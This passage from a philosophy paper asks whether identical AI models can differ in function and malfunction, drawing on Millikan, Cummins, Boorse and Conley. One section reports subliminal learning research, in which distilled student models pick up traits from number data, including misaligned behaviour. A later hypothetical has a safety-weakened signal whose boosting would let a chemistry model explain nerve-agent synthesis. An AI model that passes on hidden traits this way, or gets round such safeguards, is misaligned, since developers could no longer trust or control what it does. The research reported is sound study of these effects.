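This also suggests how large duplicates could differ in function. Imagine two labs run the same training on the same replies. One lab scores each reply against medical records, while the other asks people for their opinions, which happen to be right every time. The scores are identical, so the updates and final weights are too. Both models later repeat a popular falsehood about a new drug. A defender of the historical view could say that only the first lab's model has failed at its function, because only its training favoured agreement with the records.

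The contrast is less sharp if the people in the second lab were right because they had learned the facts. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that people, too, are often connected to the things they talk about only through other people's words. An indirect connection therefore doesn't by itself show that training selected for belief instead of truth. Which of the two it selects for probably varies between training runs. For example, if a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass automatic tests, the reward depends on what the programs do, whatever anyone believes about them.

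### The one-weight networks

The one-weight example is a difficult test for the historical view. Both networks reached *w* = 2 in a single update, but that update made the halving network worse at halving than it was with a weight of 0, so an improvement at halving cannot explain why its weight is 2. If functions come only from effects that training favoured, this network has no function and cannot malfunction.

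The case for giving the doubling network a function is also weaker than it seems. The training program calculated the update from the error at *w* = 0, before the network had ever run at *w* = 2. The network's success at doubling therefore cannot explain how the weight got to 2, though it can explain why another update would leave the weight there, since there is no error left to correct.

If the doubling developer makes that extra update and the halving developer does not, the networks are still duplicates. On the historical view, one network now has a function and the other does not, but neither malfunctions.

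A small change to the example produces a malfunction. Suppose the second developer uses a lower learning rate, reaches the correct weight of 0.5 and continues training. The weight stays at 0.5 because that value halves the input. A disk fault then overwrites it with 2. This network now malfunctions, because its function is to halve the input and it can't. Its duplicate has the same weight but works correctly, because its function is to double the input. This conclusion assumes that the function belongs to the network, or to the place where the weight is stored, and not to the value 0.5, which the fault erased.

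On Millikan's theory, the original example might also involve a malfunction. She holds that a thing can have a *derived* function if something with its own function produced it, in the right way, as a means of performing that function. In an application to the brain that Garson describes, a connection between neurons could get its function from the evolved mechanism that determines which connections are kept. A training program might similarly have the function of producing networks that fit their examples, since programmers kept and copied programs that did so. The halving network would then have halving as its function, even though no update favoured halving. However, the program's learning rate was too high, so it is debatable whether the program produced the network in the right way.

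### The Swampman objection

Many philosophers reject premise 2 because of Swampman. His heart pumps exactly as Davidson's did, and it seems absurd to deny that pumping is its function. Some defenders of the premise accept this kind of result. Butlin, for instance, thinks a perfect replica of an adult human would not immediately be an agent.

The philosopher David Papineau instead questions whether the case is relevant. He takes the historical theory to be a claim about what functions and thoughts are in the actual world, much like the chemists' discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water would not refute the chemists. Likewise, the historical theory need not match our reactions to an imagined miracle.

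This reply works best against accidental copies of large models, which are about as improbable as Swampman. It does not help with the one-weight network, because anyone who picks the weight at random from 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 will accidentally duplicate the doubling network one time in four. A historical theory has to cover this case. It implies that the random network has no function, which seems quite acceptable.

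The comparison with water has a weakness, though. Chemists could find out what samples of water had in common by examining them, but working hearts have both a history of selection and a structure suited to pumping, so examining them does not tell us which makes pumping their function. Papineau's reply answers one counterexample to the historical theory, but the theory still needs separate support, such as Millikan's argument that only history allows for malfunction.

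### Davies's argument that historical malfunction is impossible

Paul Sheldon Davies attacks that supporting argument, claiming that historical theories cannot account for malfunction at all. Sullivan-Bissett explains Davies's reasoning with peppered moths. When soot darkened the tree trunks near Manchester, birds ate the pale moths and the dark ones multiplied. We can define the group of wings broadly, to include every colour, or narrowly, to include only the dark wings that selection favoured.

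Davies argues that the historical theory needs the narrow group, which includes only dark wings, because only dark wings hid moths and so explain what selection did. Every member of that group has the successful feature, so a pale wing falls outside the group and cannot be a defective member of it. Likewise, a heart that cannot pump falls outside the group of things that selection favoured for pumping, so it lacks that function and cannot malfunction.

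Sullivan-Bissett first replies that the argument covers fewer cases than Davies thinks. Even if a heart must be able to pump to join the group, the theory does not require it to keep that ability, so a heart that once pumped and then failed through disease or injury can remain a member. She says Davies assumes the opposite without arguing for it.

Hearts that were defective from the start need a different answer, and for them she proposes a group of intermediate size. A thing belongs to it, and so has the function, if it meets two conditions:

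- it has one of a certain range of physical structures, and
- it has the right causal and historical connection to an earlier thing that had a structure in that range, could perform the function, and owed its selection to doing so.

The range includes structures that come close to working. Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, in which a mutation in a single gene, TBX5, often causes a defect in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Such a heart is close enough to normal to count as malfunctioning, but a shapeless lump of tissue is not. Swampman's heart may meet the first condition but fails the second, so it still has no function.

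Her answer seems successful for things that worked before they broke, including the network that a disk fault changed from 0.5 to 2. The original halving network is closer to a heart that was defective from birth. It has the right architecture, but it never halved anything and has no connection to an earlier network that did, so on her account it has no function. Her first condition is also harder to apply to AI. She suggests defining the range by how far a trait's genetic development may depart from that of its working ancestors, and she admits that this is vague in the abstract. Weights don't develop from genes, and it is unclear how far a list of numbers can differ from a working list and still count as a defective version of it.

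### When training does not separate two goals

Selection often favours several effects at once. A frog's visual system helps it catch flies by responding to small dark moving things. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether its function is to detect flies, food or small dark moving things, since these nearly always occurred together in the frog's evolutionary past. If this history does not determine which of these is the function, it cannot determine whether a frog that snaps at a dark pellet has malfunctioned.

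The doubling network is a simple case of this problem. Its only training example was the input 1 with the target 2, which fits doubling, adding 1 and always returning 2. Given 3, the network returns 6, which is correct for doubling but not for adding 1, which would give 4. The updates did not favour any of these goals over the others. The same thing happens on a larger scale when, for example, a game always places the coin at the end of the level, so that training rewards reaching the coin and reaching the end equally.

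A defender could reply that both effects may be functions because one is a means to the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to Othello-GPT, which tracks the board to predict moves. The reply does not help when the two goals require different outputs, as doubling and adding 1 do for every input except 1.

Another reply is to make the network's function no more specific than its training was. Its function would be to return 2 when given 1, and an input of 3 would fall outside that function. This is consistent, but it means a model could hardly ever malfunction on inputs unlike its training data, and many of the failures people worry about occur on such inputs.

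More varied training would help. A second example, with input 3 and target 6, rules out both adding 1 and always returning 2. However, any finite set of examples fits many rules. We could choose among them by asking what the developer wanted, or by noting that a network of the form *y* = *wx* can only multiply, but then the function would depend partly on something other than the history of selection. The historical view is therefore clearest when training distinguished between the goals in dispute.

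### Whether history does any work now

Two duplicates give the same outputs with the same probabilities, whatever their pasts. Critics can therefore object that a difference in historical function does not help to explain or predict what they do. If an engineer asks why a network returned 6, we can explain that its weight is 2 and its input was 3. Adding that the network's function was to halve its input does not improve the explanation or help to predict the next output.

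Dretske's work suggests a reply. The bird pecks today because a visual state triggers pecking, and that state is connected to pecking rather than to something else because it occurred with red pellets while the bird was learning. The past explains what the bird does now by explaining how it came to be wired that way.

This reply may work better for AI than for evolution. Garson doubts that natural selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes. He thinks it explains why stripes are common among zebras, while an individual's stripes depend on its parents and its development. Training changes one particular model step by step, so it explains why that model has its weights.

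*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) bases the objection on research practice. People who study the insides of models usually want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and improve performance on the tasks they now use the models for. The paper argues that, for these purposes, how a part contributes to present tasks matters more than what training once favoured, especially if the two differ.

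The historical view can accept much of this. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which are also facts about the past. A perfect forgery behaves like a genuine banknote in every machine, but its origin still makes it a forgery. Historical function could be real in the same way without being an additional force inside the model. The drawback is that an engineer would not learn from "it malfunctioned" what inside the network produced the wrong output. The engineer would learn that the network can no longer do what it was once selected for. For the network with the disk fault, this also suggests resetting the weight to 0.5, which worked before.

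## Whether copies, distilled models and merged models inherit a function

A newborn animal's heart already has a function, although natural selection has not yet acted on it. On the historical view, the function comes from the hearts of the animal's ancestors. If AI models also have functions because of their history, some should inherit functions from earlier models, and defenders of the view have to explain which methods of creating a model allow this.

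### Copying

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes two ways a thing can get a function from something earlier. In the first, reproduction, a thing has a function if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that performed that function partly because of the copied features, and if it exists because those earlier things performed it.

To inherit a function, a model must do more than resemble another model that has it. A piece of driftwood may look just like an oar, but it isn't one, because no oar played a part in shaping it. When a computer copies a model file, each weight in the copy has its value because the original had it. If a weight in the original had been 3 instead of 2, it would be 3 in the copy too. A copy of a translation model is therefore a reproduction, and if someone made it because the original translated well, it has the function of translating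 from the start.

It is less clear whether a nightly backup inherits the function, since the backup program copies every file on the disk and would have copied a bad model too. But the original's success still explains the copy's weights, because training kept them for translating well and the backup has them because the original did. This reading of the definition seems fair, since cells also copy all their genes, useful or not.

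Copying can be indirect. In *Functions and mental representation*, Sebastián (2016) imagines two people grown from laboratory-made DNA. Technicians build Dollyman's DNA from a map of Davidson's, while Randoman's comes from a random number generator and happens to produce a human being. On theories that base function on natural selection, Dollyman inherits the functions of Davidson's organs and Randoman inherits none. Sebastián thinks this counts against such theories, because Randoman could go to school and earn a PhD. Applied to AI, these theories imply that printing out a model's weights and typing them into another computer would pass on its function, but generating the same weights by chance would not.

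Copies can also acquire different functions later, as penguins' flippers did. Suppose a typing school finds that a publisher's translation model produces good practice texts, and for years copies the model to new machines only for that reason. If only recent selection counts, the school's copies now have the function of providing typing practice, while the publisher's still have the function of translating. A fluent mistranslation is a failure at the publisher but not at the school. This may be the most realistic way for duplicates of a large model to differ in function, because it requires no coincidence in training.

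### Functions that come from a producer

Millikan's second way covers things that are not copies. *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, by Roloff, illustrates it with a chameleon, assuming that its colours serve as camouflage. The mechanism that changes the chameleon's colour has the function of hiding it from predators by matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on. On a patterned cushion, the mechanism might produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. That pattern has the function of hiding the animal even though natural selection never favoured the pattern.

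This is what Millikan means by a derived function. More exactly, a product has one if

- its producer has the function of making such products,
- the producer has a further function that it performs by making them, and
- it made this product in roughly the normal way.

The product then has the producer's further function, which in the chameleon's case is hiding the animal.

The third condition includes the word "roughly" so that badly made products can still have functions. Otherwise, Roloff points out, the mechanisms that form our beliefs could never produce a false one. He applies the condition to drugs that release dopamine without a reward. Normally a reward releases the dopamine, which strengthens the brain connections behind the rewarded behaviour. Roloff argues that the connections these drugs strengthen still get a function from the learning mechanism, because the mechanism itself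 is not broken. Similarly, a coffee machine with no coffee in it fails to make coffee but does not malfunction.

Derived functions support the natural verdict in the case of the developer who wanted a network to halve its input but got *w* = 2 because the learning rate was too high. The training program did its usual arithmetic with a bad setting. If we treat that setting like the missing coffee, the program made the network in roughly the normal way, so the network has the function of halving. It cannot halve, so it malfunctions, while the first developer's identical network works properly.

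The weak point is "roughly", which Millikan does not define. With a learning rate of 1,000, the same update would have produced *w* = 2,000, and the definition does not determine whether that network would still have the function of halving.

### A faithful student of a faulty teacher

Distillation provides the clearest case in which one duplicate malfunctions and the other does not. Take the network that had learned to halve its input, with *w* = 0.5, before a disk fault changed the weight to 2. Nobody notices the fault, and a developer uses this network as the teacher for a new one that starts at *w* = 0. Given the input 1, the teacher returns 2, so 2 becomes the student's target. With a learning rate of 1, the update is

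new w = 0 − (0 × 1 − 2) × 1 = 2.

The developer then tries an input of 3. Both networks return 6, so the error is zero, and the student's weight stays at 2 because it reproduces the teacher's outputs. If reproducing those outputs is the student's function, the student performs it perfectly. The teacher's function is halving, which it cannot do, so only the teacher malfunctions even though the two networks are duplicates.

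A file copy of the faulty teacher would also have *w* = 2, but it would probably malfunction as the teacher does. It descends by copying from a network that once halved its inputs, much as a deformed heart descends from hearts that pumped. The case is harder to construct for large models, because a large student can realistically end up with its teacher's exact weights only if it starts as a copy of the teacher, and then it may inherit the teacher's function whatever its own training favoured.

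Even in the small case, one could reply that the student inherits the teacher's task. Millikan mentions a child who pronounces "sin" like "thin". She is mispronouncing "sin", not pronouncing "thin" correctly. Suppose her younger brother learns the word from her and says it exactly as she does. He is still mispronouncing "sin". Similarly, a student network could copy its teacher perfectly and still perform the teacher's task incorrectly.

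Derived functions give this reply some support. A distillation program has the function of making students that match their teachers. If developers kept using such programs because the students could do the teachers' jobs, then doing the teacher's job is a further function, which passes to the student. Our student would then have the function of halving and would malfunction after all. The faulty teacher would be an abnormal condition for the distillation program, like the drug in Roloff's example.

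However, developers distil models for several reasons. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) lists compressing a large model, transferring a particular skill and generating artificial data. An engineer might even distil a broken model to study its fault in a smaller network, and the distillation would succeed only if the student reproduced the fault. The reply is therefore most convincing for students made to take over their teacher's job. It also depends on accepting derived functions. If functions come only from effects that feedback favoured, the student does not have the function of halving, because its training never compared its outputs with correct halves.

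### What distillation passes on unintentionally

Students can also pick up traits that their developers did not mean to pass on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on these numbers, without the instruction. The student began to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour in this way.

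Later experiments reproduced the effect, but it was fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models on 10,000 number lists each, after removing any list that contained anything else. They then asked 50 questions designed to reveal a favourite animal, 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned them in up to 50.4% when it had the same default instructions in training and testing, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed those instructions for the test.

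Subliminal learning also depended on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was weak if the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found the effect only with this kind of restricted training.

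The trait may be detectable in the data even when the student does not acquire it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that searches for an instruction that would explain a set of number lists. The method often found the teacher's favourite animal, even when training on those lists had not changed the student's preferences. Changing how the students were trained then produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it. The teacher and student usually need to start from the same model, but Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trait passed between different models when the data covered a broad range of topics.

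These experiments help distinguish acquiring a trait from inheriting a function, but they do not include identical models with different functions, because none of the students was a duplicate of its teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was the original model with an added instruction, so it had the original weights, while training had changed the student's.

Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on the numbers produces a similar shift in the student. Undoing this shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference. Training favoured predicting the teacher's numbers, and the shift helps the student do that. On the historical view, the preference for an animal is therefore a side effect, like the sound of a heartbeat, and a student that failed to acquire it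 would not be malfunctioning.

The student also does not always copy the teacher's trait. In one of Amjith and colleagues' experiments, the original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers. The figure was 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 39% for students of a cat-hating teacher. The teacher's attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

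Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that training on data from a teacher instructed to prefer emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 such comparisons, covering colours, animals and other traits, the trait that gained most was not the teacher's own. If a student comes to like cats because its teacher disliked them, the teacher has influenced the student but has not passed on its preference, so the student would not inherit any function that preference may have had.

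### Merged models

A merged model has several parents, each with its own training. Suppose one developer trained a one-weight network to return its input unchanged (*w* = 1) and another trained one to triple it (*w* = 3). Averaging their weights gives *w* = 2, a duplicate of the doubling network, although neither parent was trained to double. The merged network can do neither parent's job, but it would be strange to conclude that it has two malfunctions. Its weight depends on both parents' weights but matches neither, whereas in sexual reproduction a child receives whole genes from each parent.

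Large models usually merge well only if they have a common origin, which makes it more plausible that a merged model inherits its parents' functions. Averaging does not change a weight that is the same in both parents, so a circuit that neither parent's fine-tuning altered stays intact and can keep its function.

A merged model may lack a function for its new combination of skills. If one parent translates French and the other answers medical questions, the merged model might be the first in its line to answer medical questions in French. Doing so could be a derived function if developers had kept the merging software because it combined skills successfully. Otherwise, the combination has no function until someone keeps or copies the merged model because of what it can do.

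Theorists disagree about whether an effect of a hereditary trait counts as its function just because it helped earlier organisms to survive or reproduce. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes a weak version of the historical theory, which requires only this, from a strong version, which also requires the trait to have done better than alternatives in the same environment. Buller prefers the weak version, partly because some biochemical traits may be vital even though no alternative to them ever arose.

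Suppose a developer makes one merged model, finds that it answers medical questions well in French, and copies it to a thousand servers. On the weak version, the copies have the function of answering such questions because the first model's success led to the copying, but on the strong version they do not, because there were no competing models.

If the developer tries many mergers and keeps the best, both versions can agree. In the one-weight case, mixing the parents in different proportions could give networks with weights of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The developer tests all five on the input 1 with the target 2, keeps the one with *w* = 2 and deletes the rest. This is a clearer case of selection than ordinary training, because all five networks ran and one was kept because of its output. In ordinary training, the program calculates an update before the network has run with its new weight.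 The five networks also competed with one another, as Garson's theory requires.

Developers can automate such searches. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI published a method that uses an evolutionary algorithm to find good ways of merging models. The company used it to combine a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics.

However, the candidates must face the same test. Buller gives the example of two people trying to lift identical chairs, one of which is bolted to the floor. If only one person lifts his chair, this does not show that he is stronger. Likewise, if a merged model wins because it happened to get easier questions, its success is not due to greater ability.

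Suppose one developer finds *w* = 2 by testing five mergers, while another makes the same network on the first attempt. Both keep and copy it because it doubles its input. On the strong version, only the first developer's copies have doubling as their function, and only because that developer deleted four other networks. That seems a poor reason to treat duplicates differently, which favours the weak version for AI models.

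### How an accidental model could acquire a function

On the historical view, Swampman's organs and a network with randomly drawn weights have no functions at first, but both could acquire them later.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that this could happen almost immediately. He is concerned with what Swampman's thoughts are about, but he holds that this depends on function, so his argument applies to function too. Suppose Lalor is waving away a fly when an exact double of him appears in a swamp, making the same movement. The double will soon stop if there is no fly in the swamp, but if there is one, he will follow it with his eyes, and this success will reinforce the brain states that guide his hand. Those states then persist partly because of what they do, which Lalor thinks is enough for the double to have thoughts about flies within a single act. The double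 acquires other thoughts gradually, as he comes into contact with other things.

Shea seems to require more. According to Landau and Keren, he accepts that a new Swampman's thoughts have no settled content, but thinks they acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. On either proposal, Sebastián's Randoman would have thoughts about the world long before he finished school.

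AI models are harder to fit into these accounts because using a model usually does not change its weights. If a random network with *w* = 2 returns 6 for an input of 3, its weight stays at 2 whether or not the answer was useful. Running the network therefore does not by itself give it a function. It gains one only if its success helps explain why it still exists, for example because its owner saw that the answer was useful and kept the file for that reason.

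The number of successes needed may depend on how specific the function is. A single correct answer, like a single training example, fits several rules, and further answers narrow them down. Lalor could say that the network has a function after the first check, though an unspecific one, while Shea would probably want a longer record of success. Neither proposal gives an exact number, but a function could become more definite with use without beginning at a precise moment.

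If the owner of the accidental network copies it because it doubles, the copies have the function of doubling by Millikan's first route. The original is not a copy of anything, so by that route it still has no function, even though it has the same weight and its success is the reason the copies exist. A theory like Garson's, on which a thing can get a function by being kept as well as by being reproduced, can avoid this odd result if the owner chose the original over other networks.

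These proposals also limit what an accidental model can fail at. A random network with *w* = 2, tried as a halving network, gives the wrong answer to every input except 0. Success at halving can never be the reason its owner keeps it, so it does not malfunction, even if it is useless to the owner. But if the owner had kept it for a year because it doubled, and a disk fault then changed its weight to 0.5, it would malfunction. A network trained to halve would work properly with that same weight.

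## The view that duplicates must malfunction together

On the historical view, a network with *w* = 2 can malfunction while its duplicate works properly. Yet an engineer who inspected both would find the same numbers and operations, and no damage unique to either. On the opposing view, whether a model malfunctions depends only on how it works now, so either both duplicates malfunction or neither does.

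### The argument from present working

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Duplicates respond in the same way to every input and to every intervention on their insides.
2. Whether a model malfunctions depends only on how it responds to inputs and interventions.
3. Therefore, if one duplicate malfunctions, so does the other.

The first premise follows from what duplicates are. They give the same probabilities for any input, and they also respond the same way to the same intervention, which is a change that a researcher makes to values inside a model while it runs. If a researcher changes the same value from 0.3 to 0 in both models, the models still produce the same result, so no experiment on the models alone can tell them apart.

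The second premise is appealing because it fits how we diagnose and repair faults. Suppose two hospitals use duplicates of a model that recommends drug doses, and both models recommend ten times too much for newborns. An engineer traces the error in the first model to a circuit that misplaces the decimal point. The same diagnosis is correct for the second model, and the same repair fixes it. The repair would be the same even if the second model turned out to have come from a random number generator, so it would be odd to insist that only the first had been malfunctioning. The premise also avoids the complaint that historical functions do nothing to explain present behaviour.

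However, a weakness of the hospital example is that both hospitals want safe doses, so the engineer knows what to aim for. With the one-weight networks, the developer who wanted halving would change *w* from 2 to 0.5, while the developer who wanted doubling would leave it alone. Both networks have a weight of 2, but that is a fault only if the network should be doing something other than doubling. The second premise therefore needs an account, based only on a model's present organisation, of what the model should do.

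### Function as a present contribution

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the best-known account of function in terms of present organisation. Earlier philosophers had mostly assumed that we name a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. Cummins thinks this works only for things that somebody put there deliberately. Artificial pumps can also circulate blood, so the need for circulation does not explain why an animal has a heart rather than something else that does the same job. He also imagines a stone that falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic, where local people use its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Its use as a sundial does not explain why it is there.

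What functions do explain, according to Cummins, is how a larger system manages to do something. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do its own task and the stations follow one another in the right order. A station's function is whatever task we mention when we explain how the line produces the car. More exactly, the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do φ, relative to some analysis of how *s* is able to do ψ, if and only if

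- *x* can do φ in *s*, and
- the analysis is a good explanation of how *s* can do ψ, and it relies partly on the fact that *x* can do φ.

This is causal-role function. Suppose a language model can name the capital of the country that contains Lyon. One circuit maps "Lyon" to "France" and a second maps "France" to "Paris". The first circuit's function is to identify the country, because it can do so and this helps explain how the model reaches "Paris". A duplicate that arose by chance would contain the same two circuits with the same functions.

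A part has a function only relative to a capacity that we want to explain. The heart's thumping does not help explain how blood carries oxygen, but Cummins allows that it could have a function relative to some psychological effect of the sound. Likewise, the circuit that identifies countries might have one function in answering geography questions and another in writing travel brochures.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain AI models by finding out what their internal parts do, use a similar idea. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the field's philosophical background includes a definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what they do and how they fit together.

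Switching a part off isn't enough to find its causal role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives the example of a brain region involved in zebra finches' singing. Briefly silencing it disrupts the song at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover. Similarly, when researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), later parts partly compensate, by different amounts on different inputs. A part can therefore have a function even if the model works without it. Cummins makes the same point about his left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from his blood even though the right one could do so alone.

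Conversely, a part may carry useful information without contributing to the capacity in question. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an internal signal that indicates when a model's reasoning has gone wrong. The researchers inserted internal states from a correct attempt at a problem into a wrong one, which should have helped if the signal controlled the reasoning. The change did not correct the reasoning, and they concluded that the signal only reflects how well the calculation is going. On Cummins's definition, the signal has no function in the model's ability to solve problems, although it might be useful to a person monitoring the model.

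### Whether anything can malfunction

Under Cummins's first condition, a part has the function of doing φ only if it can do φ. A part that loses the ability therefore also loses the function, so it cannot malfunction. This objection led Millikan to define a part's function by its history.

Most diseased hearts still pump, only badly, but this does little to answer the objection. Conley (2023) observes in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* that the objection returns as soon as we describe the capacity more precisely. If the function is to pump at a certain efficiency, a failing heart cannot do that and so does not have that function.

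Cummins accepts this result. He grants that we sometimes say a device's function is to prevent accidents even when it cannot prevent them, but he thinks we are then referring to what its designer intended. He sets intentions aside because the things scientists most need to analyse often have no designer, or may not work as their designers intended. He includes complex computers in the second group, so his point is easy to extend to AI models. Davies, who also argued that historical malfunction is impossible, goes further. According to Conley, he holds that when we call something dysfunctional, we are projecting our own desires and expectations onto it.

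If Cummins and Davies are right, duplicates always match, but only because neither can malfunction. Even the dose model that endangers newborns would not be malfunctioning. This is a serious drawback, since the second premise was appealing because of cases in which both duplicates seemed to be faulty.

### Comparison with what is typical

Christopher Boorse agrees that a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping, but he thinks we can still compare it with other hearts. According to Garson's *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Boorse's standard is what a part typically contributes to survival and reproduction among members of the same species who are of similar age and the same sex. For Boorse, a disease is a state that reduces some functional ability below what is typical for that group.

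Boorse's comparison gives a sensible result for a damaged copy of an AI model. If a thousand copies of a translation model run on different machines and a memory fault makes one translate badly, that copy counts as malfunctioning because it performs below what is typical. We can tell this without knowing how the original was trained.

But two duplicates can belong to different comparison groups. Suppose a network with *w* = 2 belongs to a group of a hundred networks, all with *w* = 2. Its duplicate belongs to a group in which the other 99 networks have *w* = 0.5. Halving is typical in the second group, and the duplicate cannot do it. By Boorse's standard, the duplicate is defective and the first network is not. This can happen even if both had the same training, because the result depends on which other networks we compare them with.

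A defender of the second premise could insist on choosing the group by internal features alone, so that duplicates always belong to the same one, but a suitable group is hard to find. Models with the same architecture may include translators, chess players and untrained networks, and nothing is typical of all of them. If we include only models with exactly the same weights, every model is typical and none can be defective. We could include models with similar weights, but a weight of 2 is as close to 2.5 as to 1.5, and the numbers don't determine how similar the weights must be. In practice, people group models by developer, release or intended job, which are facts about their history or use.

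Karen Neander also objected that a disease can become typical. If most members of a species caught it, Boorse's definition would seem to imply that they were healthy. Garson gives the real example of frogs harmed by ultraviolet radiation. This problem is normal for AI models, because when a developer releases a defective model, every copy has the defect from the start, so no copy is worse than typical. Boorse answered that what is typical depends on a long stretch of the species' past, perhaps thousands of years. A newly released model has no such past unless we count earlier versions, and if we count them, its history matters after all.

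*Teleological Functions*, a philosopher's blog post, proposes judging a part's performance by what the organism's goals require, so a part can malfunction without any history of selection. The post also addresses a problem that the philosopher Elselijn Kingma raised. A stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running or because its owner has swallowed poison, but only the second is a malfunction. The proposed explanation is that the runner's body is diverting blood to a more urgent job. Similarly, a model that stops checking its sums because it has nearly used up its token allowance might be making a reasonable trade-off, while one that stops because of a damaged circuit is malfunctioning.

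This account applies to artefacts as well as organisms, but the goals are those of organisms. For an AI model, they would presumably be its users' goals. Two duplicates with different users could then have different functions, so this account does not support the second premise either.

### Abilities that appear only under some conditions

Conley answers the objection to Cummins more directly, by questioning what it means to be unable to do something. A doctor may tell a patient with heart failure that her heart cannot pump efficiently, but that it can with medication. These statements are consistent because the heart lacks the ability under ordinary conditions and has it under others. Similarly, a part could have a function because it can do φ under some conditions, and malfunction because it cannot do φ under normal ones.

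One example is a model that multiplies correctly only when researchers boost an internal signal. Asked for 17 × 6, it gives whichever answer has the highest score. Its arithmetic circuit scores the correct answer, 102, at 4, while a circuit that completes familiar-looking text scores 112 at 10, so the model answers 112. If researchers multiply the arithmetic circuit's signal by 3, the score for 102 rises to 12 and the model answers correctly. A healthy version of the model gives 102 a score of 12 without the boost.

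In both versions, the right answer requires that someone ask the question and that the arithmetic signal be stronger than 10. The signal is already that strong in the healthy version, so someone only has to ask, while in the weak version someone must also boost the signal. Conley treats these as two related abilities with the same result and the same full list of conditions, differing only in which conditions someone still has to bring about. He ranks one ability below another if it needs everything the other needs and something more.

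On this account, a part is dysfunctional if it has a function but its highest-ranking ability to perform that function falls below the one we treat as normal. If the normal ability is to multiply when asked, the weak arithmetic circuit is dysfunctional. It has the function of multiplying because the whole model's ability to multiply depends on it. A circuit for French grammar is not a dysfunctional multiplier, because boosting it would not help the model multiply.

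Real models can fail in similar ways. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) attributes some arithmetic errors to circuits that are not active enough, and describes how to amplify the relevant neurons while the model runs, without changing its weights. The model's confidence before amplification helped predict whether it would work. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the attention heads associated with the task, and did so more strongly. This is a correlation, so it does not by itself show that boosting the heads would correct the errors.

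In another case, the calculation seems to work but never affects the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" to every question in a test of judging validity, and was therefore right exactly half the time. But the margin by which it preferred "yes" to "no" tended to be larger when "yes" was correct. Ranking the cases by this margin scored 0.887, where 1 would be perfect. The model never answered "no" because the margin never fell below zero. If the margins had run from 3 to 7, for example, a cut-off of 5 instead of 0 would have made the answers reflect this difference.

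Conley's account shows how a theory based on present abilities can allow for malfunction. Duplicates have the same abilities under the same conditions, as the second premise requires. But Conley deliberately leaves open which ability counts as normal. He mentions statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions, people's attitudes and nearby possibilities as ways to choose it, and allows that different choices may suit different purposes. Several of these could differ between duplicates.

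Suppose two developers train chemistry models that end up with the same weights. Each model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but only if someone boosts a signal that is normally too weak to affect its answers. The first developer weakened the signal so that the model would refuse such requests, while the second wanted a model that answers every chemistry question. The first would call the weak signal a safeguard and the second would call it a fault, but nothing inside the models supports one description over the other.

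It is also unclear which conditions should count. Any one-weight network can halve its input if its weight is 0.5. If we allow that condition, even the network meant to double its input has an ability to halve it, which we could then call impaired. Allowing researchers to boost signals but not to rewrite weights would not draw a sharp line, because multiplying the output of the network with *w* = 2 by a quarter has the same effect as changing its weight to 0.5. Conley holds that a fuller theory of function must supply the list of conditions.

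### Whether these theories secretly depend on history

Garson argues that a theory of function should distinguish functions from accidents and allow for malfunction. He claims that none of the main theories that supposedly avoid appealing to history can do both without appealing to it.

Boorse's theory openly includes a species' past in what counts as typical. The philosophers Bigelow and Pargetter say that a part's function is what it tends to contribute to survival in the animal's natural habitat. But if the Arctic ice melted suddenly, the ice would still be a polar bear's natural habitat for some time. Garson suspects that "natural habitat" really means the surroundings in which the species recently thrived.

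Followers of Cummins often say that a part is dysfunctional if it cannot do what parts of its kind usually do. Garson replies that, by this standard, no heart would be dysfunctional if everyone's heart stopped at once, unless "usually" covers the past. Some followers of Cummins suggest instead that a dysfunctional part is one that does not do what people want. But people would prefer teething not to hurt, and teething is not a dysfunction. We would have to limit the standard to what people can reasonably expect, and Garson thinks such expectations must rest on how the parts have usually worked.

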